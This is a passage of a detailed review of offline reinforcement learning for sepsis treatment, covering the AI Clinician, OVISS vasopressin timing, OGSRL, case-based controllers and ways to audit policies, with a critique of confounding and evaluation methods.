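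The comparison also depended on how the team estimated the doctors' habits. When they repeated that estimate with 500 different clusterings, the lower confidence limit for the AI policy was above the upper limit for the doctors in only 66.4% of them.

As a second piece of evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that patients who received roughly the recommended doses had the lowest mortality, and that mortality rose as doses went further above or below the recommendation. But patients received vasopressors only 17% of the time, and the AI would have given them 30% of the time, so clinicians and the AI must both have chosen no vasopressor at least 53% of the time. Since doses matched closely 58% of the time, nearly all the matches were cases where neither gave the drug. Patients who don't need vasopressors are generally less ill, so they would tend to survive more often whether or not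 the advice was good.

In February 2019, Jeter and colleagues challenged the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and criticized the "relatively little oversight" of such research. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) then described their work in more detail in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Gottesman and colleagues had already shown how few patient charts can support an estimate for a sepsis policy of this kind.

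Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how much results on the same task depend on the researchers' choices. They compared 10 policies using nine measures of performance, three rewards and 13 groups of patients, in 17,550 evaluations. The policies included BCQ, conservative Q-learning, a network that imitated doctors, and deliberately naive rules such as random doses, no drugs or the maximum dose. The ranking changed considerably with the measure and the reward, and random dosing sometimes beat the learned policies. Luo and colleagues argue that researchers should always include naive rules, because a measure that ranks one of them above the doctors may be faulty. Komorowski and colleagues did compare their policy with random dosing and with no drugs, and it scored higher than both, but this is reassuring only if their measure is sound.

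### Five hundred cases can still mislead

Even a perfect estimate of what the charts contain could support bad advice because of confounding, which occurs when something affects both the treatment a patient receives and how the patient fares. Suppose a state contains 1,000 patients with the same recorded measurements, but half look well to the doctor at the bedside and half look ill. With or without vasopressors, 90% of those who look well survive, and 60% of those who look ill survive. Doctors mostly give vasopressors to patients who look ill.

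| Treatment | Patients who look well | Patients who look ill | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressors | 90 of 100 survive | 240 of 400 survive | 66% |
| No vasopressors | 360 of 400 survive | 60 of 100 survive | 84% |

The drug has no effect on survival, but it appears to lower it by 18 percentage points. Each treatment has 500 cases, so a threshold of 5, 20 or 400 cases would allow both, and the agent would choose to withhold the drug. Having ten times as many patients would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

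This kind of confounding is likely in sepsis records. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) uses the same Boston database and warns that doctors probably relied on information missing from it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the sickest patients as the main difficulty, because they receive different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture. If doctors give more fluid to sicker patients, this bias could explain why the AI Clinician recommends less fluid. It is harder to explain this way why the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often.

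Clustering can also mix patients who differ on recorded measurements, as the coarse arthritis tree did. More groups would make the patients in each one more alike but leave fewer cases per treatment, which is why Komorowski and colleagues used no more than 1,000. A support threshold makes this tradeoff harder, because the easiest way to reach the required number of cases is to use coarse groups.

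Alif and colleagues measured how often such estimates lead to wrong conclusions. They applied the ICU-Sepsis method to a simulator whose true behaviour they knew, and looked for pairs of policies where the well-recorded treatments were enough to establish which policy was better. When they used the true effects of those treatments, none of the 152,237 conclusions was wrong. When they estimated the effects from simulated records, in this simulator and in a set of artificial problems, about one conclusion in ten was wrong. They traced these errors to the estimation and to the grouping of patients.

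The AI Clinician team addressed one source of confounding. Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because further treatment is futile, and an agent could learn to copy them, so the team excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the recorded period, and died within 24 hours of that point. But this rule also removes patients who died because a doctor stopped the drug too early, while keeping those who survived the same decision, so it could make stopping look safer than it is.

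### Four hazards that doctors often accept

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, audited the AI Clinician without reading its table. They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often doctors and the AI made them across 984,269 recorded data points.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
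|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

A support restriction offers little protection against three of these four hazards, because doctors accept them so often. In total, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079, about 6% fewer. The AI did better than doctors on three hazards, and the difference on the fourth was not statistically significant. The test probably overstates the certainty of these results, because it treated data points as independent although each patient supplied many of them. Festor and colleagues suggest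 that some of the doctors' decisions may have been reasonable, since doctors often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. The number of hazardous decisions fell to 18,929, which was 12% fewer than the doctors made. The policy's estimated value dropped from 99.5 to 90, at least partly because the new reward subtracts points for hazards. They conclude that the system became safer with little loss of performance, but the scores are hard to interpret. The doctors scored 0, which on the original scale would mean that as many patients died as survived.

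This audit is easy to follow because the hazards fit in a table of four rows, and it would work equally well on an unrestricted neural network. It can find only hazards that someone thought to list. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes a related test that alters a patient's measurements in a controlled way and checks whether the agent's doses respond as treatment guidelines would suggest. The usual measures assess how well an agent imitates doctors, not whether it follows clinical principles.

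### What doctors do with the advice

Once such a system is in use, bedside doctors may be the last people able to catch a bad recommendation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressors for 16 patients each, from a set of 24. Depending on the patient, a doctor saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's suggestion, or that suggestion with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

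Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion shifted their fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with doctors who had no advice for the same patient. Those who also saw an explanation shifted it by 85. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings did not predict whether they followed the explained advice. Clinicians' favourable comments on a policy deserve similar caution.

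The experiment measured how much the AI's advice influenced clinicians. It could not count how many of the AI's errors they caught, because nobody knew the right doses for these patients. Nagendran and colleagues cite a more worrying result from dermatology, where only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use a sepsis tool on real patient cases. Explanations generally increased their confidence in the AI. The clinicians sometimes ignored or trusted a recommendation as a whole, but they often followed one part and rejected or delayed another, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "negotiation". For instance, a clinician might accept the fluid dose but wait before starting vasopressors. Negotiation lets a clinician remove a dangerous part of the advice,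 but it can also produce a combination of doses that is rare in the records, even when the original recommendation was common.

Other experiments included deliberately unsafe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, researchers labelled the AI's advice for six simulated sepsis patients as safe or unsafe. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the labels. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the simulation mentioned earlier, one example of unsafe advice was a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The researchers also tested whether another person could persuade doctors to change their first decision.

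In these experiments, doctors see one recommendation at a time, which is closer to bedside use than to an audit of a whole policy. The experiments don't compare restricted policies with unrestricted ones, so they can't show whether a restriction helps doctors catch errors.

### Keeping the patient's condition inside the data

A policy can choose a common treatment at every step and still bring a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts both the treatments and the conditions they lead to. Its method, OGSRL, learns a boundary, called a guardian, around the recorded combinations of condition and treatment. It also learns a model of how patients respond and uses it to predict the conditions a policy would lead to. Training then looks for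 the policy with the highest reward among those that rarely cross the boundary. Two further limits come from medical knowledge: blood oxygen should stay at or above 92%, and urine output should not fall below a set minimum.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays from the Boston database. The guardian made a large difference to the version that relied on the learned model of patients. Without the guardian, the policy almost never agreed with doctors and averaged a reward of 7.7, compared with 73.5 for the doctors. With the guardian, it agreed with doctors 55% of the time and averaged 111. This is strong evidence that the restriction kept the policy from going badly wrong where the model was unreliable.

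The theoretical guarantee is less convincing. By the stated formula, about 13 records could be enough to be 95% sure that the boundary lies entirely inside the well-covered region, given a margin of one percentage point in the share of records left outside it. That is implausibly few for a boundary in 15 dimensions. The formula squares the number of records, but the standard inequality for this kind of problem squares the margin and would require about 15,000 records.

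Estimated mortality was 1.4% under the best policy and 6.3% under standard care. These estimates should not be read as actual death rates, because the standard-care figure is well below the 11.3% hospital mortality that Komorowski and colleagues reported for similar patients in the same database. When Yan and colleagues added the guardian to conservative Q-learning, reward rose, but so did estimated mortality, slightly, from 4.9% to 5.5%.

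Confounding remains a problem because the patient model is built from the same charts. If sicker patients received a treatment for unrecorded reasons, the model will predict that the treatment harms people, even if the treatment is well inside the boundary. *EHR-MPC* (2026), another sepsis project that simulates patients, argues that agreement between simulation and importance weighting is stronger evidence than either method alone. That is true for some kinds of error, but both methods can be wrong in the same direction if they rely on the same confounded records.

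Yan and colleagues also argue that staying within the data makes a policy more interpretable by keeping it close to accepted practice. They measured agreement with doctors but did not test whether reviewers could predict the policy's choices or find its errors. A clinician can easily debate the limits on oxygen and urine output, but can't interpret a boundary defined by 13 measurements and two doses. Agreement with doctors is also an awkward measure of interpretability for a policy meant to improve on them. The policy that agreed with doctors most often, at 91%, had an estimated mortality of 5.5%, while the policy with the lowest estimated mortality disagreed with them almost half the time.

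## OVISS: one yes-or-no decision about vasopressin

The AI Clinician chose among 25 dose combinations every four hours. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) gave their agent two options each hour, to start the drug vasopressin or not. Because no rule about recorded cases limits the agent, the study is a useful test of how much a narrow choice alone helps a reviewer.

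### When to add a second drug

Septic shock is sepsis with blood pressure so low that the patient needs drugs to raise it. Doctors start with norepinephrine, which narrows the blood vessels. High doses can disturb the heart's rhythm and cut off blood flow to the fingers and toes. Vasopressin narrows the vessels by a different route, so adding it may let doctors use less norepinephrine. Doctors disagree about who should get vasopressin and how soon.

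Randomised trials have not settled the question. In the 778-patient trial VASST, 35.4% of patients on vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 39.3% on norepinephrine, a gap that chance could explain. The gap was wider among patients in less severe shock, with 26.5% dying on vasopressin and 35.7% on norepinephrine. A later trial, VANISH, gave vasopressin early, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.16 micrograms per kilogram per minute (the unit for all doses below unless stated otherwise). It found no significant difference in deaths (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*). The current international guideline (Prescott and colleagues, 2026, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*) suggests adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is rising, but its recommendation doesn't specify a norepinephrine dose.

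### What the agent sees and what it earns

Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the agent on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals who were already receiving norepinephrine. Each hour, the agent received 14 measurements, including blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, urine output, lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen) and a score for organ failure.

*OVISS*, Hrishee Vaidya's appraisal for the intensive-care research review website The Bottom Line, lists the agent's rewards. The agent earned 1 point for every hour the patient survived and lost 20 if the patient died. It also earned 1 point each if lactate fell, if low blood pressure recovered or if the norepinephrine dose fell within the next few hours, and 3 points if the organ-failure score fell.

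A patient's record ends when the shock resolves or the patient leaves intensive care. Vaidya points out that this reward, which counts only survival and death, gives the same score to a patient who leaves after 24 hours as to one who dies after 44.

The team then compared the learned rule with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals:

| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
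| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median organ-failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule came out 31 points ahead of the doctors under importance weighting (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, the odds of death were lower when care matched the rule, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of these patients died in hospital, so the odds ratio corresponds to roughly five fewer deaths per 100 patients.

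The 31-point gain is harder to interpret. If it is on the scale Vaidya describes, preventing every death would remove only about 8 points per patient in death penalties, so most of the gain would have to come from longer survival and better measurements. Kalimouttou and colleagues also report gains of 25 to 35 for each part of the reward. These can't add up to 31, so the scale is unclear.

### Two options can still lead far from practice

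Doctors gave vasopressin to 3,186 of the external patients. The rule would have recommended it for 8,884, including only 2,362 of those who received it. Following the rule would therefore have meant starting the drug in about 6,500 patients who never received it and withholding it from about 800 who did. The rule's decision on whether to give vasopressin at all differed from the doctors' for about 72% of patients, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each patient.

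Both options were common overall, since 908 of the 3,608 patients used to develop the rule received vasopressin at some point. Restricting an agent to a few familiar actions therefore doesn't ensure that its policy will resemble doctors' practice, because it can give nearly every patient a treatment that doctors give to about a quarter of them.

OVISS had only two options because the researchers wanted to answer one clinical question. Neither the paper nor its appraisals describe a rule that limited the options by data density. The algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, estimates the value of each option by repeated regression on the records. Vaidya notes that it can select an action nobody took in a given condition, and that OVISS included no penalty for doing so.

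A support threshold might have blocked some early starts in mildly ill patients, because 908 starts spread over 14 measurements leave some conditions with few cases. But wherever both options met the threshold, the agent could still have chosen vasopressin every time.

*Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares several authors with OVISS, gives some idea of what a softer form of caution would do. Its experiment trained a yes-or-no vasopressin agent with the penalty that conservative Q-learning puts on rarely recorded actions. The agent agreed with doctors 52% of the time without the penalty, 45% with a weak penalty and 59% with a stronger one. Never giving vasopressin would have agreed with them 61% of the time.

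### What the narrow choice makes easier

If vasopressin stays on once started, the rule's whole plan for a patient is either the hour at which to start it or a decision never to start it. OVISS covers 120 hours, so there are 121 possible plans. A reviewer can quickly compare any of them with a patient's chart.

The old records can also provide more evidence about such a policy. Doctors started vasopressin in exactly the hour the rule recommended for 338 patients. For about 500 more, doctors did not start it and the rule would not have either. So about 8% of patients received what the rule would have given throughout, compared with 0.6% for Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policy, which had 25 dose combinations. The two studies differ in other ways, but having fewer options is probably a large part of the reason. Still, 8% is a small share, and the OVISS article reports no effective sample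 size. Among the 628 patients held back from the California hospitals, the rule's estimated gain was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

The narrow choice also lets people summarize the result as a pattern in which the rule starts vasopressin in more patients, earlier, and at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did. Prescott and colleagues could compare this directly with their own practice. Guideline panel members who use vasopressin start it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3, between the rule's 0.20 and the 0.37 at which doctors in the study started. Nobody could compare a table of 750 patient groups and 25 doses with practice in one sentence.

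But the pattern only summarizes the rule. A quarter of the recommended starts came at norepinephrine doses below 0.08 and another quarter above 0.45, so a doctor who starts vasopressin at 0.20 isn't following OVISS. The rule also didn't start vasopressin earlier at every hospital. At the Boston hospital in the study, its median start was an hour later than the doctors'. The low dose may also partly reflect local habits, because doctors at the California hospitals already started vasopressin at 0.14.

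The rule is still hard to read. Even if each of the 14 measurements could only be high or low, a reviewer would have 16,384 combinations to check. Kalimouttou and colleagues used a method called SHAP, which estimates how much each measurement contributed to a recommendation. Time since shock began, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate mattered most. A reviewer can use these results to decide which measurements to look at, but can't predict from them what the agent will recommend.

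A one-line rule would solve that problem, and OVISS tested three. They started vasopressin when lactate passed 4, when the norepinephrine dose passed 0.7, or when blood pressure was still low after 12 hours. All three did worse than the doctors. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, object that these rules start vasopressin much later than current guidance suggests, and propose a norepinephrine dose of 0.25, a lactate of 2 or a limit of six hours as fairer comparisons. Without such comparisons, we can't tell whether the 14-measurement model beats a well-chosen one-line rule.

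### Would the patients have done better anyway?

Patients whose care matched the rule may have differed from other patients in ways that nobody recorded. Murray and colleagues list several unrecorded factors, including antibiotics and whether doctors had dealt with the source of the infection. A unit that gives antibiotics promptly may also start vasopressin early, and its patients would then do better even if vasopressin made no difference.

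Kalimouttou and colleagues measured how strong such a factor would need to be with an E-value:

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

R is the apparent reduction in risk, expressed as a ratio above 1. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the usual approximation is R = 1/√0.81, or 1.11, which gives the published E-value of 1.46. This means an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both matching the rule and survival by a ratio of 1.46 each. Applying the formula to the weaker end of the confidence interval gives about 1.27, so a factor with links of that strength could make the result statistically inconclusive. Something as important as prompt antibiotics could plausibly reach either figure.

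The result also depended on the researchers' choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval that included 1 (no effect). Two checks for false positives found nothing, which is mildly reassuring.

One secondary result looks too precise. The odds ratio for needing a kidney machine was 0.47, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.49, but only about 1,900 of the external patients used one. With so few, the interval should be more than twice as wide.

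Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, used two of the same databases to imitate a randomised trial of adding vasopressin within three hours. In the larger database, they estimated that adding it raised mortality by 1.6 percentage points (interval from a 7.8-point reduction to a 5.5-point increase). That range includes the five-point reduction implied by OVISS, so the two studies don't contradict each other. In the new analysis, patients given vasopressin had been on more than twice as much blood-pressure medication as those left on norepinephrine alone.

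Murray and colleagues also think the benefit in OVISS is larger than earlier trials suggest. They compare its odds ratio of 0.81 with a risk ratio of 0.95 from pooled trials, but the two measures are not interchangeable. At a death rate of 41%, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.88. Prescott and colleagues pooled nine trials of adding vasopressin, with 1,439 patients, and found a risk ratio of 0.89 (interval 0.79 to 1.01). The size of the benefit OVISS reports is therefore plausible. The trials offer much less support for its particular rule, because none of them tested it.

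### A trial of earlier vasopressin

The Cleveland Clinic has begun a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin (NCT06709573). FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot planned for 300 patients in one intensive-care unit. The hospital's record system prompts doctors to start vasopressin. According to Clinical Trials Finder, the prompt appears at a norepinephrine dose of 10 to 20 micrograms per minute in the early group and 20 to 35 in the standard group.

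For a patient weighing 80 kilograms, those ranges are 0.13 to 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.44 in the units used above. The first contains the OVISS rule's median of 0.20, and the second contains the doctors' 0.37. The trial therefore tests something close to the one-line summary of OVISS, a lower dose threshold, rather than the full rule, which uses 14 measurements.

There is no sign that OVISS inspired the trial. The trial's listings don't mention OVISS or reinforcement learning. It started on 29 April 2025, six weeks after OVISS appeared, which is very little time to design and approve a trial. Its main contact on MediFind, Gretchen Sacha, had led a separate observational study of vasopressin timing.

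WhichTrial's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* lists the trial as recruiting, with completion expected in May 2026. FindATrial's entry, reviewed in June 2026, still gave only an estimated enrolment and no results. The trial mainly tests whether the prompts lead doctors to start the drug at different doses. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 41% to 36% would take about 3,000 patients. A larger trial of vasopressin is due to finish in December 2027, and DecenTrialz's *vasopressin for septic shock pragmatic trial* lists its size as 2,050 patients.

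Testing the full rule would be harder. Vaidya warns that the decision to start vasopressin interacts with everything else doctors are doing at the time, and OVISS gives no advice on their other decisions.

### Adding the norepinephrine dose

Zou and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier work, including OVISS. Researchers have often modelled one drug and the early phase of treatment, but doctors adjust norepinephrine and vasopressin together, from the first dose until they withdraw both. OVISS does not cover how to change the norepinephrine dose once vasopressin is running, or when to stop either drug.

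Their agents choose whether to give vasopressin and set the norepinephrine dose, either freely or from 3, 5 or 10 bands. The table shows estimated gains over doctors under the OVISS reward. The agreement figures come from separate training runs with a simpler reward.

| Agent's choice each hour | Options | Estimated gain (95% interval) | Agreement with doctors' norepinephrine dose | Agreement from random picks |
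|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin only | 2 | 5.5 (2.0 to 9.1) | – | – |
| Both drugs, 3 dose bands | 6 | 9.0 (2.6 to 15.3) | 56% | 33% |
| Both drugs, 5 dose bands | 10 | 27.8 (19.8 to 35.8) | 26% | 20% |
| Both drugs, 10 dose bands | 20 | 29.5 (20.1 to 38.3) | 13% | 10% |

With more options, estimated gains rose, but agreement on the dose fell almost to chance. The gains are weak evidence that patients would benefit. The method used to estimate them weights each hour's reward by that hour's decision alone, instead of multiplying the weights over the stay, so it ignores how an earlier change in treatment would have altered the patient's later condition. Zou and colleagues also switched off the conservative penalty for these runs, so nothing discouraged the agents from choosing rarely recorded doses.

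Another version limits changes in the norepinephrine dose to at most 0.1 up or down in an hour. Doctors could easily understand and debate that limit, because it comes from clinical practice rather than a count of cases. But it didn't make the rest of the policy predictable. The agent gave vasopressin 12% of the time with one setting of the conservative penalty and 83% of the time when the penalty was ten times as strong.

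Zou and colleagues argue that dose bands and limited steps make the recommendations more interpretable, but didn't test this with clinicians. Their menu also leaves out part of normal practice, because it caps norepinephrine at 0.5. According to OVISS, the median dose in one of their two databases was already 0.68 when doctors added vasopressin.

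## Decisions that point to the recorded cases behind them

Even when a policy is too complicated to read, a reviewer may be able to check its decisions one at a time if each can be traced to recorded cases. With OVISS, a doctor can find out which measurements led it to favour vasopressin, but not which earlier patients it learned that from, so a reviewer can't check its decisions this way.

In *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) built the Accountable Offline Controller (AOC), an agent that can show the recorded cases behind its decisions. They want such an agent to avoid aggressive extrapolation, give a clear basis for each decision, cope with little data, adapt to new guidelines without retraining, and work even if the records contain no measure of success. They do not list simplicity as a goal, and a full description of AOC's policy would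 include a neural network and every stored record, but each decision comes with a short list of cases.

### Matching a new patient with a mixture of old ones

AOC keeps its training records and calls them the decision corpus. Each record holds what the agent observed, what happened before, the action, and a score v for what followed, such as the total reward from then on. Patients' histories differ in length and content, which makes direct comparison awkward. AOC therefore trains a neural network to turn each situation, together with a possible action, into a short list of numbers, b. The network learns to choose these numbers so that a linear formula can predict the score from them. If a mixture of old cases reproduces the new patient's numbers, the same mixture of their scores gives an estimate for the new patient:

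if b(new) = Σ w_c · b(case c), then estimated value = Σ w_c · v_c

The weights w lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

Suppose b has only two numbers and the ward is considering treatment B for a new patient at position (1, 2). Three earlier patients on B surround that position. Each patient's score is how many of the next 30 days they were alive.

| Earlier patient | Position | Days alive | Weight | Contribution |
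|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | 30 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Q | (4, 0) | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| R | (0, 4) | 20 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Mixture | (1, 2) | | 1 | 20 |

The agent estimates 20 days under treatment B, repeats the calculation for other treatments, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. A reviewer can open the three charts and redo the calculation.

Many sets of old cases could surround the new patient. AOC picks the set that encloses the smallest area (or volume, if b has more than two numbers). This set has at most one more case than b has numbers. Trying every set would take too long, so in practice AOC searches only among the nearest cases. The cases it picks are usually close matches, but a long, thin triangle can have a tiny area even if its corners are far from the patient.

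If no set surrounds the patient, AOC uses the closest position a mixture can reach and measures the remaining gap. For a patient at (3, 3), that position is (2, 2), halfway between Q and R, so the gap is 1.4 and the estimate is 15 days. The linear formula that fits the three patients predicts 7.5 days at (3, 3). Sun and colleagues prove that the difference between these two figures can't exceed the gap times a constant, a limit of 7.9 days here. The proof doesn't limit how far the estimate can be from the patient's actual outcome, because it compares the mixture only with the network's own prediction.

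To limit extrapolation, AOC rejects the actions with the largest gaps. In most of the experiments, at each step it drew 100 possible actions at random and kept the half with the smallest gaps. Half the actions therefore pass even when the data support none of them, so the agent never defers. A fixed limit on the gap would let the agent defer when every action exceeds it. This might work well, since the gap rose clearly when Sun and colleagues disturbed a simulated walking robot.

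Neither version requires a minimum number of similar cases. In the example, the estimate depends on three patients, with an effective sample size of 2.7. If patient R had died immediately, the estimate would have fallen from 20 days to 10.

### How well AOC performs

In the main test, the agent has to balance a pendulum without knowing whether its controls work normally or in reverse. This imitates a hospital where patients respond differently to the same treatment. The best scores are just below zero. With 300,000 recorded steps, AOC scored −1.25, slightly better than the best black-box method at −1.34. A simpler agent that relied on the nearest recorded cases scored −671.

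Rejecting poorly supported actions was essential to this result. When AOC kept 90% of the actions instead of half, its score fell to −503, and with no filter it fell to −853. A stricter filter that kept only 30% lowered the score only slightly, to −2.05. AOC also needed to search among about 20 nearby precedents to build good mixtures. It scored −510 with 10 precedents and −671 with one, which would have been easiest for a reviewer to read.

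The claim that AOC copes with little data is less convincing. In a simulated moon landing, it matched the best black-box method when it had a million recorded steps (254 against 255). With 100,000 steps it averaged 101, below the 150 that the recorded runs achieved, and with 200,000 steps it still scored lower than those runs.

In a walking task with more measurements and more complex actions, AOC failed when it drew its candidate actions at random, scoring −90. When a neural network trained to copy the data proposed the candidates, AOC scored 277, compared with 209 for the network alone. In that setup, the cited cases show why AOC chose one proposal over another, but not why the network made those proposals.

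A maze test showed how people can steer AOC by editing its records. Four agents had each covered only half of a journey, and AOC combined their routes to complete it. Of 100 journeys, 42 went through an upper gate and 50 through a lower one. When Sun and colleagues included four copies of one upper-gate agent's records, 76 went through the upper gate. This gives an overseer a simple form of control, but the copies added no new evidence, so accidental duplicates could shift decisions in the same way. Dozens of nearly identical hourly records from one patient might also do so.

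The healthcare test used records of more than 6,000 patients on a general ward in California. The records included 43 measurements and one decision, whether to use an oxygen device. They contained no reward, so AOC imitated the doctors by combining their decisions in the cited cases. It predicted doctors' choices about as accurately as a neural network did, which shows that citing cases need not reduce accuracy. The test measured only agreement with doctors, so it doesn't show that patients would benefit.

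The cited cases can also help identify patients who may need a doctor's attention. If some of the surrounding patients received oxygen and others didn't, the new patient lies near the boundary between the two groups. Sun and colleagues give examples but don't report whether AOC made more mistakes on such patients.

### Why a precedent can mislead

A reviewer can read the cited charts but can't easily check why the network rates them as similar. The network was trained only to predict outcomes, so it may place two quite different patients close together because it predicts equally good outcomes for them. Sun and colleagues motivate their method by pointing to earlier patients who had the same medication, but the procedure doesn't require the cited cases to involve the recommended treatment.

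Similarity is easier to dispute when people choose the weights by hand, as in DPRL's nearest-neighbour policy. In a 2020 hypotension study, researchers and an intensive-care doctor gave blood pressure and urine output a weight of 15, lactate 10 and creatinine 3. Another doctor could object to the weight for creatinine, but changing it would change the precedents and possibly the recommendation.

A treatment with only a few precedents can also look good by luck, like treatment C on the ward, and the agent cites whichever treatment looks best. If five treatments each have a 70% survival rate and three separate precedents, there is an 88% chance that at least one has a perfect record. With 20 precedents each, the chance is below 1%. Citing cases therefore works better with a minimum number of cases, and a reviewer should also see the cases for the treatments that the agent rejected.

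Citing more precedents would not remove confounding. In the earlier vasopressor example, an agent could justify withholding the drug from a patient who looks ill by citing dozens of patients who survived without it, although most of those survivors had looked well. Sun and colleagues warn that similar patients on the same treatment can have different outcomes, and advise caution when the cited outcomes vary widely. Most of the cited patients in this example would have survived, so their outcomes might not vary enough to prompt caution. Someone who read the full charts might notice what the measurements missed, but the progress notes that Zhang and colleagues read gave no reasons for particular treatments.

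### Tracing a policy's estimated value

Recorded cases can also help a reviewer check the estimated value of a whole policy. Matsson (2023) notes in *Understanding and Evaluating Policies for Sequential Decision-Making* that such an estimate is "just a number", perhaps with a confidence interval. It doesn't show where the new policy differs from current practice or how those differences affect the result.

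Matsson and Johansson (2022), in *Case-based off-policy evaluation using prototype learning*, evaluate a new treatment policy using prototypes, a small set of representative cases that a model selects while learning to predict doctors' decisions. For each prototype, a reviewer can compare what doctors tend to do with what the new policy would do, and see whether the two overlap enough in the records to evaluate the policy. The method also divides the policy's estimated value among the prototypes, showing which kinds of patient account for a gain. Restricting the model to a few prototypes introduces some bias, because it describes doctors' habits less flexibly and its errors carry over into the importance weights.

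Matsson's *Prototype-Based Off-Policy Evaluation* applied this to the AI Clinician, using ten prototypes. The test followed the AI Clinician for only the first decision and the doctors after that, to keep the estimate stable. No type of patient benefited greatly. This gives some reason to doubt the large advantage claimed for the AI Clinician, but a single decision might make little difference even if the whole policy worked.

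Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for single recorded steps, or transitions, that an estimate depends on too heavily. The influence of a transition is

|estimate without the transition − estimate with it| / |estimate with it|

The method flags any transition whose removal would change the estimate by more than 5%, and an expert then judges whether the transition is typical. If a flagged transition leads to a condition where no similar patient received the treatment the policy would choose next, the method classifies the policy as impossible to evaluate.

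The more similar cases support an estimate, the less any one of them affects it. When the estimate is an average of N cases, removing one shifts it by the distance between that case and the average, divided by N − 1. With 20 cases, the shift is one nineteenth of that distance, and with two it is the whole distance.

Gottesman and colleagues tested the method on 346 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure. The policy always chose the most common treatment among the 50 most similar records, so it stayed very close to clinical practice. Even so, six of the 6,863 transitions had an influence above the 5% limit. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody treated. The intensive-care doctor on the team saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable blood pressure, and concluded that the reading was an error or a brief, harmless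 dip. Another appeared to show late treatment of a patient who had deteriorated, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected each record, the method no longer flagged it.

This is good evidence that a clinician can find real faults by reading very few records. It also shows that keeping a policy close to common practice doesn't protect its estimated value from a single bad measurement. But the study involved one doctor and didn't count the errors the method missed. The method would miss confounding spread over many patients. In the vasopressor example, removing any one of the 1,000 charts would change either treatment's survival rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, even though the comparison between the treatments is badly wrong.

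### Do cited cases help people reject bad advice?

In the most direct medical test, showing physicians similar cases did not help them catch the AI's errors. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, asked 69 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays with an AI that was right two thirds of the time. In some cases the physicians also saw four X-rays from other patients who had the diagnosis the AI suggested. When the AI was right, these examples raised the physicians' accuracy from 64% to 69%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 27% with or without the examples.

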